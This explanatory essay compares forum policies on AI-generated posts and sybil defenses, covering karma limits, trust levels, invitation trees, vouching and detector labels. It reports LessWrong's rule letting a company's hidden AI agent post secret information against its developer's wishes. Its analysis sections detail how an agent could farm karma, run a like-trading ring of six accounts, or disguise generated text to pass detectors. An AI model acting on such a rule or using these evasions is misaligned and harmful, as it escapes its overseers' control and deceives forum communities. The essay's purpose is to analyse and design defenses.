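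### Human accounts and generated posts

Reddit has adopted a much weaker check. In March 2026, it announced that accounts showing signs of automation would have to verify that a human was present. According to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*, Reddit would start with Face ID and passkeys, which are login keys that a person unlocks on their own device. It was also considering World ID. Permitted bots get an "[App]" label, and most users never see a check.

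Reddit says a passkey shows only that "a human probably did something", according to Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*. One person can use passkeys for several accounts, so the check helps against unattended bots but hardly helps against sockpuppets. Checking government documents is Reddit's least preferred way to verify users, and it does so where the law requires it.

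Other companies have gone further with World ID, mainly to prevent impersonation and fraud. Zoom planned to use it to verify people on video calls, and DocuSign was testing it for digital signatures. Dina (2026) reports in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* that the foundation raised the money in July 2026 to expand World ID's use on these services and the dating app Tinder. Singal (2026) describes similar tools for banks in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*. These companies want to know that a real customer approved a payment or joined a call, and don't care who wrote the customer's text.

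A personhood credential shows that a person enrolled and used it to open an account. It can't show that the person wrote, believes or has even read what the account posts, which matters a great deal on an expert forum. When Reddit introduced its checks, it said it would rely on votes and moderators, not the checks, to deal with posts that people write with AI.

Most people who send LessWrong a theory they developed with a chatbot would pass any test of personhood. Asking for a new proof with every post wouldn't help, because they could paste in the chatbot's text and then pass the check themselves.

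## Vouching, invitation and earned standing

A forum can also admit newcomers on the judgement of people who already take part. Moderators can read a newcomer's first post, members can vouch for someone they know, and newcomers can gradually earn more privileges through readers' votes. Newcomers don't have to show identity documents, and the people judging them learn whether they have anything useful to say, which can't be learned from a personhood credential.

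### First posts on LessWrong

*[New] Rejected Content Section* explains why LessWrong's moderators started their public page of rejected posts. Approving a bad first post and leaving readers to vote it down would waste many people's time, and the post could turn up in search results. But if the moderators blocked it privately, nobody outside the team could notice a mistake. The page usually gives a reason for each rejection.

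The standard reasons for rejection include an unclear introduction, muddled reasoning and ignoring what others have written on the subject. Posts about AI have to meet a higher standard because so many are submitted. Authors who disagree with a rejection can message the moderators, raise it in a monthly discussion thread or write a post about it.

One moderator compared a first post to an admissions essay, which should be easy for a busy reader to assess. This standard counts against some good work that is hard to judge quickly. The moderators disagreed about short stories. One didn't want to accept any from new users, because the first few paragraphs don't show whether a story is good, and preferred that newcomers first post something easier to judge. The same reasoning would apply to a long, original argument.

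First-post review also can't control what an account posts later, so LessWrong limits how often new and unpopular members can post.

### Rate limits tied to karma

*Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* sets out the limits as they stood in January 2025. "Recent karma" in these rules is the total of other people's votes on a member's last 20 posts and comments. The main limits on comments were:

| Member's karma | Most comments allowed |
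|---|---|
| Total below 5 | 3 a day |
| Total below zero | 1 a day |
| Recent karma of 1 or less, and total below 2,000 | 3 a day |
| Recent karma of −1 or less, from at least 3 downvoters | 1 an hour |
| −30 or less in the past month, from at least 5 downvoters, and total below zero | 1 a week |

New members were also limited to two posts a week. The moderators prefer these limits to bans because people can improve and try again. The EA Forum later adopted the same system, partly because more new users were posting a lot of low-quality generated text.

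The minimum number of downvoters is meant to stop one angry person from silencing another, but a moderator admitted that it works badly. Suppose a member's last 20 comments have a total score of 6, and three people have each downvoted one. If an opponent then strong-downvotes two comments by 4 points each, the total falls to −2. The member already has enough downvoters, so the hourly limit applies. People who write a lot are the most exposed, because they collect a few downvotes even when most readers like their comments.

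A member who had run into the limits advised others to post comments that nobody would vote on, to push their unpopular ones out of the 20-comment window. At three comments a day, that takes about a week. The moderators said they would manually impose harsher limits on anyone who tried to manipulate the system. But a language model can write 20 inoffensive comments in a minute, and they would look much like a polite newcomer's.

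### Levels that software awards

Many specialist forums run on Discourse, software that promotes members automatically. According to Discourse, a new member reaches level 1 by opening five topics, reading 30 posts and spending ten minutes reading. Level 2 requires visits on 15 days, an hour of reading, replies in three topics, and at least one like given and one received. Members keep both levels even if they become inactive.

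Level 3 depends on a member's activity over the last 100 days. By default, members must visit on half of those days, reply in ten topics, give 30 likes and receive 20. The likes they receive must come from at least five people on at least seven days, which stops two friends from promoting each other. Only staff can award level 4.

These requirements make sense for people, since someone who has read a forum for weeks probably knows how its members behave. But an agent can open pages and scroll for as long as necessary without learning anything. A determined operator can also get around the rule about five people by running six accounts, so that each receives likes from the other five. If each account gives 36 likes, spread evenly over the others and over several weeks, each also receives 36. The pattern of mutual support would be obvious, but only to someone who looked for it.

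Discourse is also making level 3 easier to reach on busy forums. According to its *Default changes for trust level 3 requirements*, new defaults cap the reading requirement at 2,000 posts, down from 20,000. They also prevent newly promoted members from losing the level for 100 days, up from 14. An operator who reached level 3 with generated replies could then keep it for those 100 days without further effort.

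### Farming karma

Karma accumulates with volume as well as quality. A LessWrong moderator told one established member that nearly 1,000 karma from almost 900 comments was not a great sign, because it averaged only about one point per comment. That average may be good enough for someone who wants privileges more than respect.

Suppose a generated comment takes two minutes to produce and earns one point on average. An account can then get past LessWrong's limits for new members with five comments, which take ten minutes of work spread over two days. Reaching 2,000 karma, which exempts an account from one of the later limits, takes about 67 hours. A member who spends 20 minutes on each comment would need 667 hours. If an agent writes the comments, the operator spends almost no time. Buying an established account is even faster, and the buyer keeps its karma.

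In *SybilLimit*, a paper on defending computer networks against false identities, Yu, Gibbons and colleagues point out that monitoring past behaviour is often not enough, because false accounts can behave well at first and attack later. Raising the thresholds for earning standing would mostly burden honest newcomers.

Forums can make karma farming harder by replacing total karma with the number of comments that score highly, for instance 15 points or more, as one LessWrong member suggested. An account with 2,000 one-point comments would then have no standing. But a newcomer's good comment on a quiet thread may never get 15 points, and a group of sockpuppets could push a mediocre one past that threshold.

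Letting karma unlock extra voting power is more dangerous than letting it unlock free posting, because other members can't see how an account votes. If a farmed account posts rubbish, readers will notice and downvote it. A forum could therefore let newcomers post freely fairly soon but wait much longer before giving their votes extra weight. A moderator could also read a sample of a member's comments before approving the extra weight. At ten minutes per member, checking 50 members a year would take a little over eight hours.

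### Staking karma on generated work

During the argument over LessWrong's March 2026 policy, a member who wanted to publish AI-assisted research asked whether authors could spend karma to have such work kept apart from the usual "LLM crap". The member also suggested giving anyone with at least 100 karma a credit account, whose balance would go negative if they repeatedly posted bad generated work. The moderators chose marked blocks for generated text instead.

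A stake changes the earlier inequality *p* > *C*/*B*, in which *B* is the value of acceptance, *C* the cost of writing and *p* the chance of acceptance. If the author also loses a stake worth *S* when readers reject the post, posting pays when *pB* − (1 − *p*)*S* > *C*, or

*p* > (*C* + *S*) / (*B* + *S*).

In the earlier example of a post that a model writes in 2 minutes, the threshold was about 0.3% when acceptance was worth 10 hours of the author's time. If the author also stakes karma that they value at 10 hours, the threshold rises to 50%, the same as for an unstaked post that takes 5 hours to write. Authors get the stake back when their posts succeed, so they lose almost nothing by posting good generated work. Overconfident authors would still post too often, but they would lose karma with each failed post and eventually run out.

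A forum can rely on stakes only if karma is hard to replace. If an author can farm another 100 points in 3 hours and 20 minutes, a 100-point stake is worth at most that much of their time, and the threshold falls to about 25%. If an agent does the farming, the threshold falls almost to what it was without a stake.

Newcomers have no karma to stake. An established member could stake some for them, which would give the sponsor a reason to read the post first. Someone would also have to decide when a post has failed. If a low score counted as failure, authors could lose their stakes for unpopular opinions, or because a rival used extra accounts to downvote them.

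### Cutting a bad branch

Lobsters, a site where programmers share and discuss links, accepts only people whom an existing member has invited. As MentionMe's *Lobste.rs* describes, each profile shows who invited that person, and anyone can view the whole tree of invitations. A small example shows how such a tree helps moderators:

- Ana, the founder
  - Ben
    - Chloe
    - Dev
  - Emil
    - eight accounts that Emil secretly runs
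    - Farah
      - Gita

Suppose the moderators notice that three of Emil's eight accounts always vote together. They can see that Emil invited all three and check the rest of his branch, whereas on an open forum they would have to search all the other accounts. Cutting the tree at Emil removes him and everyone below him, a total of 11 accounts. Nine of these belonged to Emil, but the other two belong to Farah and Gita, who are honest and can return if Ben or another remaining member vouches for them. If both return, the tree has six people. Emil needs a new invitation to come back, and Ana has reason to be more careful.

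Counting invitations isn't enough to find someone like Emil. Yu and colleagues explain that an honest member may bring in many people, directly or through others, and so look like an attacker. A professor who has invited 40 students would stand out far more than Emil with his nine invitations. Moderators have to look at how the invited accounts behave. Lobsters members can't easily do this for their own invitees, according to *Comments of people you've invited*, a March 2026 feature request for a page showing those invitees' latest posts.

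The more blame inviters bear, the fewer strangers they will invite. If a good newcomer benefits the inviter by *G* and a bad one harms them by *L*, inviting someone is worthwhile only when the chance that they are good exceeds *L*/(*G* + *L*). If *G* and *L* are equal, that threshold is 50%. If *L* is nine times *G*, it is 90%, and the inviter will mostly invite friends and colleagues. Lobsters' founder, stein (2023), was proud of the invitation tree but said that the site hadn't grown into what he had hoped. He didn't blame the tree, but requiring invitations probably didn't help.

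### Endorsement and open-source vouching

The preprint server arXiv uses a milder form of vouching. A first-time submitter in a field needs an endorsement, which until January 2026 usually came automatically with a university email address. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that most first-time submitters now need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. Ralph Wijers, chair of arXiv's editorial council, said the change was meant to deter unskilled beginners from submitting rubbish, and that AI had generated a large fraction of the fraudulent submissions. In mathematics, according to arXiv's *Math Endorsement*, submitters can still get automatic endorsement if they have an institutional email address and have claimed a paper that a co-author submitted earlier.

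Checking newcomers makes sense on arXiv because Data & Society reports that the site's surge in submissions came mainly from new submitters. Endorsers should know the person or look at the paper, and refuse anyone who doesn't know the basic facts of the field, but they don't have to check that the paper is correct. arXiv can suspend endorsers, but it keeps their names private, so a careless endorser has less reputation to lose than someone who invites a troll to Lobsters.

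Open-source software projects have a similar problem with pull requests, the changes that outsiders propose to a program's code. In February 2026, the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch, a tool that can automatically close pull requests from anyone without a vouch. Posting as mitchellh, he said that AI had removed the natural barrier to entry that used to let projects trust people by default. Willison (2026) notes in *Vouch* that each project decides who gets a vouch and how. Maintainers can also block people by "denouncing" them.

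Vouch keeps these decisions in a plain text file, and one project can read another's. According to the documentation reproduced in ecosyste.ms' *mitchellh/vouch* (2026), people who have proved trustworthy in one project can then count as trustworthy in others. A programmer with a good record wouldn't have to start again each time. But sharing lists can also spread mistakes. If ten projects copy a list on which a maintainer has wrongly denounced someone for "AI slop", that person has to persuade the first maintainer or appeal to all ten. A reader may also mistake one careless vouch, copied by ten projects, for ten separate opinions, as with the five members who repeat one chatbot's claim.

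rosslazer, in *Show HN*, describes an index that collects these files and gives each programmer a score, counting vouches from popular projects more heavily. A project's popularity shows that people like the software, but it doesn't show how carefully the maintainers choose whom to vouch for. Even so, vouching leaves outsiders a way in. Some projects have simply stopped accepting any outside contributions, as ezyang (2026), in *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs*, reports.

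### How many false accounts get in per link

An operator can create thousands of false accounts and have them all vouch for one another. It is much harder to persuade honest members to vouch for them. If members are points on a map and relationships of trust are lines between them, the false accounts form a large cluster that only a few lines connect to everyone else. Computer scientists call these lines attack edges. Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues (2006), in *SybilGuard*, used this idea to limit how many false accounts get in, however many exist:

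1. Each member sends a route of fixed length, *l* steps, from person to person along the lines. Every person on the map always forwards routes that arrive by a given line along the same outgoing line. Two routes that cross the same line in the same direction therefore stay together from then on.
2. Each account registers itself with the people along its route. If several routes have merged, only one account can register at the same step.
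3. An honest member accepts a newcomer if their two routes meet and the newcomer has registered at the meeting point.

If two honest members' routes are long enough, they will almost certainly meet, for the same reason that two people in a fairly small group probably share a birthday. A false account's route has to cross an attack edge before it can meet an honest one. All the routes that cross the same attack edge merge and differ only in how many steps they have left, so there are fewer than *l* places to register, and fewer than *l* false accounts can get in through that edge.

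SybilLimit, a later version of the method, replaces the single long route with many short ones and admits far fewer. For *n* honest members, and leaving out constant factors, the guarantees are:

| | SybilGuard | SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| False accounts accepted per attack edge, at most | √*n* log *n* | log *n* |
| The same, in a simulation with a million honest members | About 2,000 | About 10 |
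| Number of attack edges must stay well below | √*n* / log *n* | *n* / log *n* |
| The same, in the simulation | About 15,000 | About 100,000 |
| Attack edges needed for false accounts to outnumber honest ones | 500 | Nearly 100,000 |

Yu and colleagues also prove that no method of this kind can do much better, because each must let in at least about one false account per attack edge.

Both methods assume that the network of honest members is "fast mixing", meaning that a random walk along the lines soon ends at a place that hardly depends on where it started. Yu and colleagues found that 10 to 20 steps were enough in data from two social networks and a database of computer scientists' joint papers. Both methods also need the lines to stand for strong trust between people who know each other. If an upvote or a friendly exchange of comments counted as a line, a model could create attack edges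 as easily as it farms karma. *EigenKarma trust at scale*, an EA Forum proposal to filter posts through each reader's personal network of trust, would face the same danger if people began to trust strangers because of a few good comments.

The guarantee is less reassuring for a small forum, because trust graphs protect well against a flood of false accounts but much less well against a handful. The logarithm of 1,000 is half the logarithm of a million, so if the simulation's result also scales with the logarithm of membership, SybilLimit would admit about five false accounts per attack edge on a forum with 1,000 members. An operator who needed only four votes would then have to fool just one person, while getting 20 votes would require fooling four.

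Honest outsiders can also look like a cluster of false accounts. If 30 researchers at a university in Nairobi all know one another, but only one has met anybody from the forum, they look on the map exactly like an operator with one attack edge and 30 accounts. *SybilShield* (2013) found that earlier methods wrongly rejected more honest people when a network contained several separate communities, and proposed a method that makes fewer of these mistakes. A forum could also have somebody talk to the researchers.

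### Joining the Alignment Forum

The Alignment Forum relies on personal trust more than any other site discussed here except Lobsters. One researcher who had published on AI safety filled in its application form and expected an answer. A moderator later explained that the team doesn't reply to these forms, and that "information submission" might be a better name for them. The moderators rarely invite anyone without a long record of alignment research they consider good.

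The researcher accepted that the bar could be high, but objected that outsiders couldn't tell where it was because the forum published no acceptance rates or examples of a sufficient record. The researcher had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than to get a post onto the forum, and warned that other academics might see an "old boys' club", especially when they learned that the usual way in was to post on a website about rationality and hope that a member noticed.

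The moderator replied that membership of the Alignment Forum is more like a seat on a conference committee than permission to submit a paper. Anyone can post on LessWrong and get comments and votes immediately, which few journals offer, and members can then promote the post to the Alignment Forum. Researchers value the Alignment Forum largely because little of what they find there wastes their time. Giving feedback on every submission would take two or three full-time staff. The moderators had considered trial memberships, but almost everyone they consulted expected people to be angry when a trial ended without an invitation.

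The researcher had also asked whether their record was good enough. The moderators had already considered it and decided it wasn't, at least without more highly relevant papers or excellent references. But the moderator admitted they might have a blind spot about transparency research, which studies what happens inside AI models, and thought the team might later feel silly about the decision. The comparison with a conference committee is fair, but this admission supports the researcher's complaint. When a few people choose members by whose work they already value, they can easily miss good work in an area they don't follow.

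The discussion did improve the process by letting authors ask the moderators about a LessWrong post that hasn't appeared on the Alignment Forum after a day. The moderators will say within 24 hours whether they will promote it. The moderator was getting one or two such requests a month and could handle ten times as many. Requests about just 4% of the posts that LessWrong accepted in February 2026 would have used up that capacity.

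arXiv's outsiders have less recourse. In *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher describes asking arXiv for an alternative to endorsement, and then for an accommodation because of a disability. The researcher had proposed that arXiv hold such papers provisionally until its own staff could review them. arXiv answered that it couldn't make exceptions.

Nobody has measured how many good contributors these barriers turn away, and forum members disagree about the likely effect. One LessWrong member argued that for a qualified newcomer, even having to deal with a moderator is a serious deterrent. Another said they rarely replied to posts because the conversations were so often disappointing, and that they would comment more if the bar to entry were much higher. Both effects are probably real. Moderators can review the posts they rejected, but they have no record of people who decided not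 to apply.

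## Rules for generated text: bans, labels and votes

After admitting someone, a forum still has to decide how much of their posts a model may write. LessWrong and the EA Forum have both rewritten their rules on this because moderators couldn't enforce the first version or members misunderstood it.

### One minute per 50 words

LessWrong's 2025 policy let established members use a model as a writing assistant if they added significant value and vouched for everything in the text. As a rough guide, they had to spend at least one minute per 50 words, leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand, and avoid the stereotypical style of an AI assistant. The writer Gwern's *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy* had earlier proposed the looser standard that a person must improve generated text before posting it.

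At an ordinary reading speed, 50 words take 12 seconds, so a minute is enough to read them several times and make real changes. At a minute per 50 words, a 3,000-word post needs an hour. In the earlier example, acceptance is worth ten hours of the author's time, so an hour's work is worthwhile only if the author sees more than a 10% chance of success. When a model writes the post in two minutes, that threshold is 0.3%.

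But moderators can't see how long an author spent on a post or what the author verified, so they mostly enforced the rule about style. One member pointed out that an author could get around this rule by telling the model not to write that way. LessWrong later admitted that the style rule had amounted to a ban on LLM writing, and that moderators had enforced it fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on everyone else.

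The policy made two exceptions. Members could put generated text of any quality in a labelled section that readers had to click to open, as long as the post made sense without it. They could also quote a model to analyse its output, if they named the model and explained how they had prompted it. Neither exception applies to first-time writers, because a later note on the policy forbids them to use any AI text.

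### Marked blocks and automatic rejection

In March 2026, LessWrong replaced the advice about time and style with a definition of "LLM output":

| Counts as LLM output | Doesn't count |
|---|---|
| Text that an LLM wrote entirely | Text that a person wrote and an LLM lightly edited |
| Text that a person wrote and an LLM substantially edited | Text that a person wrote using facts, arguments or examples found with an LLM's help |
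| Text that an LLM wrote and a person edited | Code |

The policy's only explanation of "substantially" is "We'll know it when we see it." The moderator Oliver Habryka clarified in the comments that changing a few scattered sentences is light editing, while rewriting several sentences in a row or adding paragraphs is heavy.

Authors must put LLM output in a special block whose header names the model. The site's detector ignores these blocks, but the software rejects a post if the rest of it scores above a certain threshold. Automatic rejection previously applied only to new users, but the March policy extended it to established members, and the moderators said they would also lower the threshold. Moderators probably won't approve a newcomer's post that consists entirely of these blocks. Established members may publish one, but the moderators advise them to pay attention to the votes and comments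 it gets.

Authors who used a model heavily but stand behind every sentence can ask the moderators before publishing for permission to leave out the blocks. Members quoting someone else's text that looks generated can put it in a block labeled with the author's name and "suspected LLM usage".

Some members called the new policy a ban, while a moderator said it was almost strictly more permissive than the old one. The written rules support the moderator, because authors can now publish generated text in the main body of a post. But established members who had ignored the old rule without trouble now have to get their posts past the software. With the policy, LessWrong also released an editor that lets an AI agent add text, comments and blocks directly to an author's draft.

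Agents that post by themselves still need a human collaborator, unless they have important, little-known information. This exception is in effect a whistleblowing rule for an AI system that a company is hiding, and it applies even if somebody wants the information kept secret. According to the policy, it is most likely to cover an agent that is the only copy of itself, is at or beyond what most experts think possible, and is unknown to the public.

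### Why disclosure failed on the EA Forum

The first version of the *EA Forum LLM-use policy*, published on 7 May 2026, required authors to say at the top of a post if a model had written much of it. This requirement lasted eight weeks.

Disclosure went wrong in two ways, according to the *EA Forum LLM-use policy* as revised on 3 July. Some authors added unnecessary notes when they had used AI only for research or not at all. One commenter thought the forum's default warning box had scared these authors into adding them. Others posted low-effort generated text with a note claiming that they had substantially edited it and endorsed the result.

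Together, these errors make a note nearly useless. Suppose 20 of 100 posts are mostly generated, and 15 of them have a note. Another 20 of the 100 have a note only because their authors asked a model for feedback on what they had written. A reader who skips every post with a note avoids 15 generated posts but misses 20 human ones, and still sees the other five generated posts. Reading the notes doesn't help much if the 15 people who disclosed generated posts all say they edited carefully.

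Even an honest disclosure of AI use can leave readers unsure what the author thinks. Before the policy existed, NickLaing asked forum members how many of a post's words they would let a model write (*How much of a post are you comfortable for AI to write?*, 2026). One member, Evander H., replied that using a model was fine as long as authors owned every word and said how they had written the post. Evander called words "the delivery mechanism" and disclosed that Claude had helped draft the comment. When NickLaing asked whether Evander really believed all of that, Evander agreed that there was more to it and wrote, "I was wrong and influenced by Claude!"

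Since July, the forum's software has scanned every new post and given it one of four labels:

- no label
- "Partly AI-written"
- "Mostly AI-written"
- "~Entirely AI Written"

Each label covers a range of detector scores, so a small error in the score usually doesn't change the label. The moderators set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI writing would get no label. Authors can describe how they used AI but don't have to.

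An author who disagrees with a label can email the moderators, or report their own post and explain what is wrong. Good detectors rarely flag ordinary human prose, so most disputes will probably be about edited text, where the label and the author's objection may both be partly right.

The forum only asks people to disclose AI use in comments and "quick takes" (short informal posts), and doesn't label either. This leaves a gap because comments are the easiest way to farm karma.

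The preprint server SocArXiv made the opposite choice in March 2026. Its policy encourages honest disclosure and relies on human judgement instead of automated systems (Cohen, 2026). This may work better there than on the EA Forum, since preprints usually carry their authors' real names and an author caught lying has more to lose.

Neither LessWrong nor the EA Forum seems to have revised its policy again by early December 2026, though the EA Forum was still considering an option to hide AI-assisted posts.

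### Bans, and a rule based on responsibility

Reddit's r/opensource, where people share software whose code anyone can use and change, adopted a much harsher rule in October 2026. *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the rule excludes any project that "uses AI, is made by AI, or is intended for AI". A project must also be at least a year old and have an existing community and about three contributors. The person posting it needs a Reddit account at least a year old with significant contributions.

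Anyone who tries to post and then asks the moderators for an exception gets a permanent ban. The moderators estimated that they would otherwise receive 20 such requests a day. At five minutes each, answering them would take an hour and 40 minutes.

Most of these conditions are much easier to check than whether a model wrote something, but also exclude people who never used one. One programmer had maintained a package for nine years without AI and earned more than 300 stars on GitHub, the site that hosts the code, but the package no longer qualified because it had only one contributor. Under the rules, people who don't speak English had to find another community, because the moderators couldn't distinguish AI-written posts from AI-translated ones. Another moderator, who had learned of the changes from automatic notifications, publicly disagreed with that rule.

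PC Format's *Moderatorzy Reddita zakazują projektów open source z AI* (2026) reports that members protested and a rival subreddit appeared. Within days, the moderators promised to revisit the rules, but *Reddit's open-source AI ban is punishing the independent developers* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the matter was unresolved as of 27 October.

Narrower bans seem to have caused less trouble. The Hacker News guidelines include the rule "Don't post generated comments or AI-edited comments." The site's moderator, dang, said in July 2026 that how to enforce this was a separate question, and that there was no such rule yet for the articles people link to. Readers flag many generated articles anyway. When the posters email to complain, dang sends them a collection of readers' comments objecting to such writing.

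The words "AI-edited" make the rule awkward to apply. One user asked whether getting synonyms from a model would count, and noted that AI editing helps people writing in a second language. dang agreed that moderators need to apply this part of the rule cautiously.

MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians, bans only generated mathematics. Moderators will probably delete it and take back any reputation the user earned from it, according to *What is this site’s policy on content generated by generative artificial intelligence*. A forum worried about karma farming could copy the reputation penalty.

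The Linux kernel project, which develops the core of the Linux operating system, accepts AI-assisted work and holds contributors accountable for it. In *Reddit’s r/opensource AI Ban Targets the Wrong Problem*, Smith (2026) contrasts this policy with the Reddit ban. More than a dozen people on r/opensource asked whether the ban now covered the kernel, arguing that its creator, Linus Torvalds, uses AI when working on it.

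Nobody seems to have compared the quality of contributions under the two approaches. Accountability is easier to enforce for code than for forum posts, because maintainers can test a change and refuse it before it affects anyone, while a post has its effect when people read it.

### Four cases under six rules

The rules differ most clearly when applied to the same cases. The last row applies the kernel's approach to writing, for comparison.

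| Rule | Light editing by a model | Dictated post that a model cleaned up | Model's draft that the author endorses | Agent posting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong, 2025 | Allowed if the author checks it and it doesn't read like a chatbot | Same | Needs significant editing, or a labelled section that readers click to open | Forbidden, with the exception for important secrets |
| LessWrong, March 2026 | Allowed | Allowed if the model only edited lightly, otherwise a marked block | Marked block, unless moderators agree to leave it out | Same as in 2025 |
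| EA Forum, May 2026 | No note needed | Note at the top if the model redrafted it | Note at the top | Not mentioned |
| EA Forum, July 2026 | Usually no label | Depends on the detector's score | Probably "Mostly" or "~Entirely" | Label, as for anyone else |
| Hacker News comments | Forbidden, but enforced cautiously | Forbidden if the model edited the words | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Linux kernel approach | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if the author takes responsibility | Fails, as nobody takes responsibility |

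Dictated posts are the hardest case to predict. A moderator reported that the four dictated posts Neel Nanda had asked about all scored 0.0 on LessWrong's detector, and so probably didn't need blocks. Another member was annoyed that the real rule seemed to be a detector, "including the one in [Habryka's] head". That is a reasonable complaint about how the policy is written, because authors can't look up in advance what a moderator will think sounds generated. They can avoid the problem by asking before publication, if they know that's an option.

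One weakness of labels is that readers learn that a model wrote the text, but not whether anyone will answer their questions about it. On the EA Forum, for example, a person who pastes in a chatbot's essay and an agent that signs up and posts by itself can get the same label.

### Let votes decide, or filter first?

Some members of both forums would rather let voters deal with generated posts. In the discussion that NickLaing started, Michael St Jules called a ban on fully AI-written posts "a blunt tool". He suggested allowing such posts, relying on votes and limits for unpopular users, and reassessing if the forum got worse. Another member later argued that low-karma posts do little harm because few people see them. Readers can also judge a post by its estimated reading time, automatic summary and author's average karma, or ask an LLM to pick the posts worth reading.

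The other side answers that long generated posts are slow to assess and take attention away from other newcomers. Suppose readers open new users' posts a total of 40 times a day, choosing roughly at random, and one reader in five upvotes a good post. If there are five posts, each gets eight readers, and a good one has an 83% chance of at least one upvote (1 − 0.8⁸). If 15 generated posts are added, each post gets two readers, and the chance falls to 36%. Even if the generated posts all end the day with no karma, as the defenders of voting expect, most of the good posts by newcomers will have none either.

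Votes don't reflect all the effort that generated text can waste. Jeff Kaufman described writing a careful reply to a post's arguments, then learning that its author hadn't really meant them and hadn't checked the AI's output properly. Votes also don't always favour a person's own words. A LessWrong member who relies on Claude to put thoughts into "normal speak" compared two comments in the same discussion. The one written with Claude had 13 upvotes, and the other had one. Two comments prove very little, but they illustrate why someone might want Claude's help with writing.

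Some evidence comes from larger sites. In *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, Gilbert (2026) cites volunteer moderators as one reason Reddit and Wikipedia contain much less generated text than LinkedIn. LinkedIn also lets readers react to posts, so reactions alone haven't kept generated text out. But many people post on LinkedIn to promote themselves, which would encourage generated text no matter who moderated the site.

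Software that filters posts first may reject a good one before anybody reads it. The EA Forum mostly avoids that risk, which LessWrong accepts. The person responsible for the EA Forum doubted that a simple rule against AI-written posts could work, and gave the example of two authors who had dictated their detailed thoughts to an LLM and got a high-quality post.

Labels could give voters much of the benefit of a filter if readers saw them before opening a post. The EA Forum reader who complained in September 2026 about the flood of posts wanted the flagged ones deleted, or at least labelled in the list of new posts. In the example above, if readers used such labels to skip all 15 generated posts, the other five would get their eight readers back. On Hacker News, levkk's *Ask HN* proposed a similar flag that would let people skip an article without lowering its rank. The request received about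 1,100 points.

### Blocks that readers miss

LessWrong's March announcement contained a section by Claude Opus 4.6, inside one of the new blocks. One reader missed the block and nearly wrote a comment accusing LessWrong of breaking its own policy. Others saw the model's name but thought it applied to only one paragraph. The block differs from the surrounding text mainly in its font, which has no serifs (the small strokes at the ends of letters). People who follow the site through a feed reader see no difference. Gwern had tried the same font change on his own website to mark editorial insertions, and found that even he often didn't notice it.

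Habryka, who designed the blocks, replied that this was mostly intentional. He said readers don't need a constant reminder, only a way to find out within about five seconds if they are curious. He worried that a more obtrusive block would discourage authors from using it, but accepted that headings inside the blocks might need to look more distinct.

Raemon, another moderator, disagreed with him and wanted the blocks to look more like quotations so that skimming readers wouldn't mistake them for the author's own words. Raemon has the better argument, because authors whose text the detector would catch have to use a block anyway, or the software rejects the post. A clearer design would mainly discourage authors with borderline cases from using the blocks.

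### Labels on good work

Nanda said he would take marked blocks to mean a "high probability of slop" and expected to start skipping them. A member interested in automated alignment research complained that authors would have to do good work and then persuade people to read it despite the label. Another suggested labelling human-written sections instead, which would feel less like a punishment.

Habryka answered that he had made the blocks subtle for this reason, and that good posts will often include text written by a model. Researchers who use AI for the work itself but write the post themselves don't need a block. The moderators were also considering letting a block show the prompt and how much a person had edited the text, which would help careful authors stand out.

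The EA Forum's moderators were less apologetic about their disclosure rule. One moderator who helped write it said it was partly meant to make using AI for final drafts slightly less convenient. A member had worried that people would work in ways that made their posts worse to avoid adding the disclosure note, but the moderator expected this to be fairly rare.

NickLaing compared disclosure to food ingredient lists. Another member replied that people need those lists because they can't see what is in their food, whereas they can judge a text by reading it. That reply holds for a short argument, but a reader who has to finish 3,000 words to judge them would want the disclosure before starting.

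Newcomers have raised a related complaint. Richard, in *A letter to the Editor*, asked LessWrong to apply "quality control, not a purity test" and publish informative posts even if AI had helped write them. Someone replied that in practice the policy is more about quality than authorship. That may reassure good writers, but it's hard to see how a detector score could measure quality.

### Do strict rules reward concealment?

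If scrupulous members obey a rule against AI writing and others quietly ignore it, those who ignore it can publish faster and will gradually write a larger share of the posts. One LessWrong member made this argument against the March policy. Another had already assumed that everyone used AI, and thought it "super silly" that some people spent time removing the signs of it.

The moderators' main answer is that software and people check posts whether or not the author has marked anything, so they don't rely on authors' honesty. Habryka also wanted the blocks to be unobtrusive so that authors would have less reason to hide their use of AI. The EA Forum's automatic labels remove the penalty for honesty more directly, because an author who admits to using AI and one who says nothing get the same label for the same text.

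Some people will still rewrite generated text until it passes the detector. Doing this by hand at least makes them read what they post, which is one purpose of the rules, but they can avoid even that by asking another model to disguise the text.

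## What AI safety research stands to lose

Some generated posts will get past any set of rules, and the damage they do can last much longer than the few minutes each reader wastes on them. Researchers on a forum share an epistemic commons, the body of claims, criticism and reputations that a field draws on and no one member owns. Like other common property, it is open to misuse, because an author who posts a plausible but unchecked claim gets all the karma, while the harm falls on whoever later relies on the claim.

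People already build on this shared material. Reinstein, who works on The Unjournal, a project that reviews research in economics and policy, has announced a prototype that collects open questions from EA Forum and LessWrong posts, along with authors' statements of what would change their minds. If a model made up one of those statements, a researcher could spend months settling a question that nobody's opinion depended on.

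### What researchers use the forums for

Forums let researchers publish without a journal. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a peer-reviewed journal now starting up, argue that alignment research has no natural home elsewhere, because traditional journals are slow and often don't know the field, and machine learning conferences favour short-term gains in what AI can do. Forum posts appear immediately, and a few get very thorough criticism, but the founders say less popular work often gets no deep expert review. Two of the four posts Neel Nanda listed in the LessWrong policy discussion show the range of what people publish on forums. One sets out a vision for research into how AI models work inside, and the other explains how to become a researcher in that area.

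Researchers get criticism of their plans through comments. When *An alignment journal* (MacKinlay and Riedel, 2026) announced the new journal on LessWrong, readers asked whether it would publish replications, how it would handle money from AI companies, and whether "alignment" was the right word for its scope. The editors answered most of these questions in the same thread.

MacKinlay and Riedel also invited readers to sign up with the journal as editors, reviewers, authors, developers or board members. Someone from The Unjournal offered to share what they had learned about fixing academic publishing. The journal has since appointed eight senior editors and seven advisers, though its staff don't say how many came through the forum.

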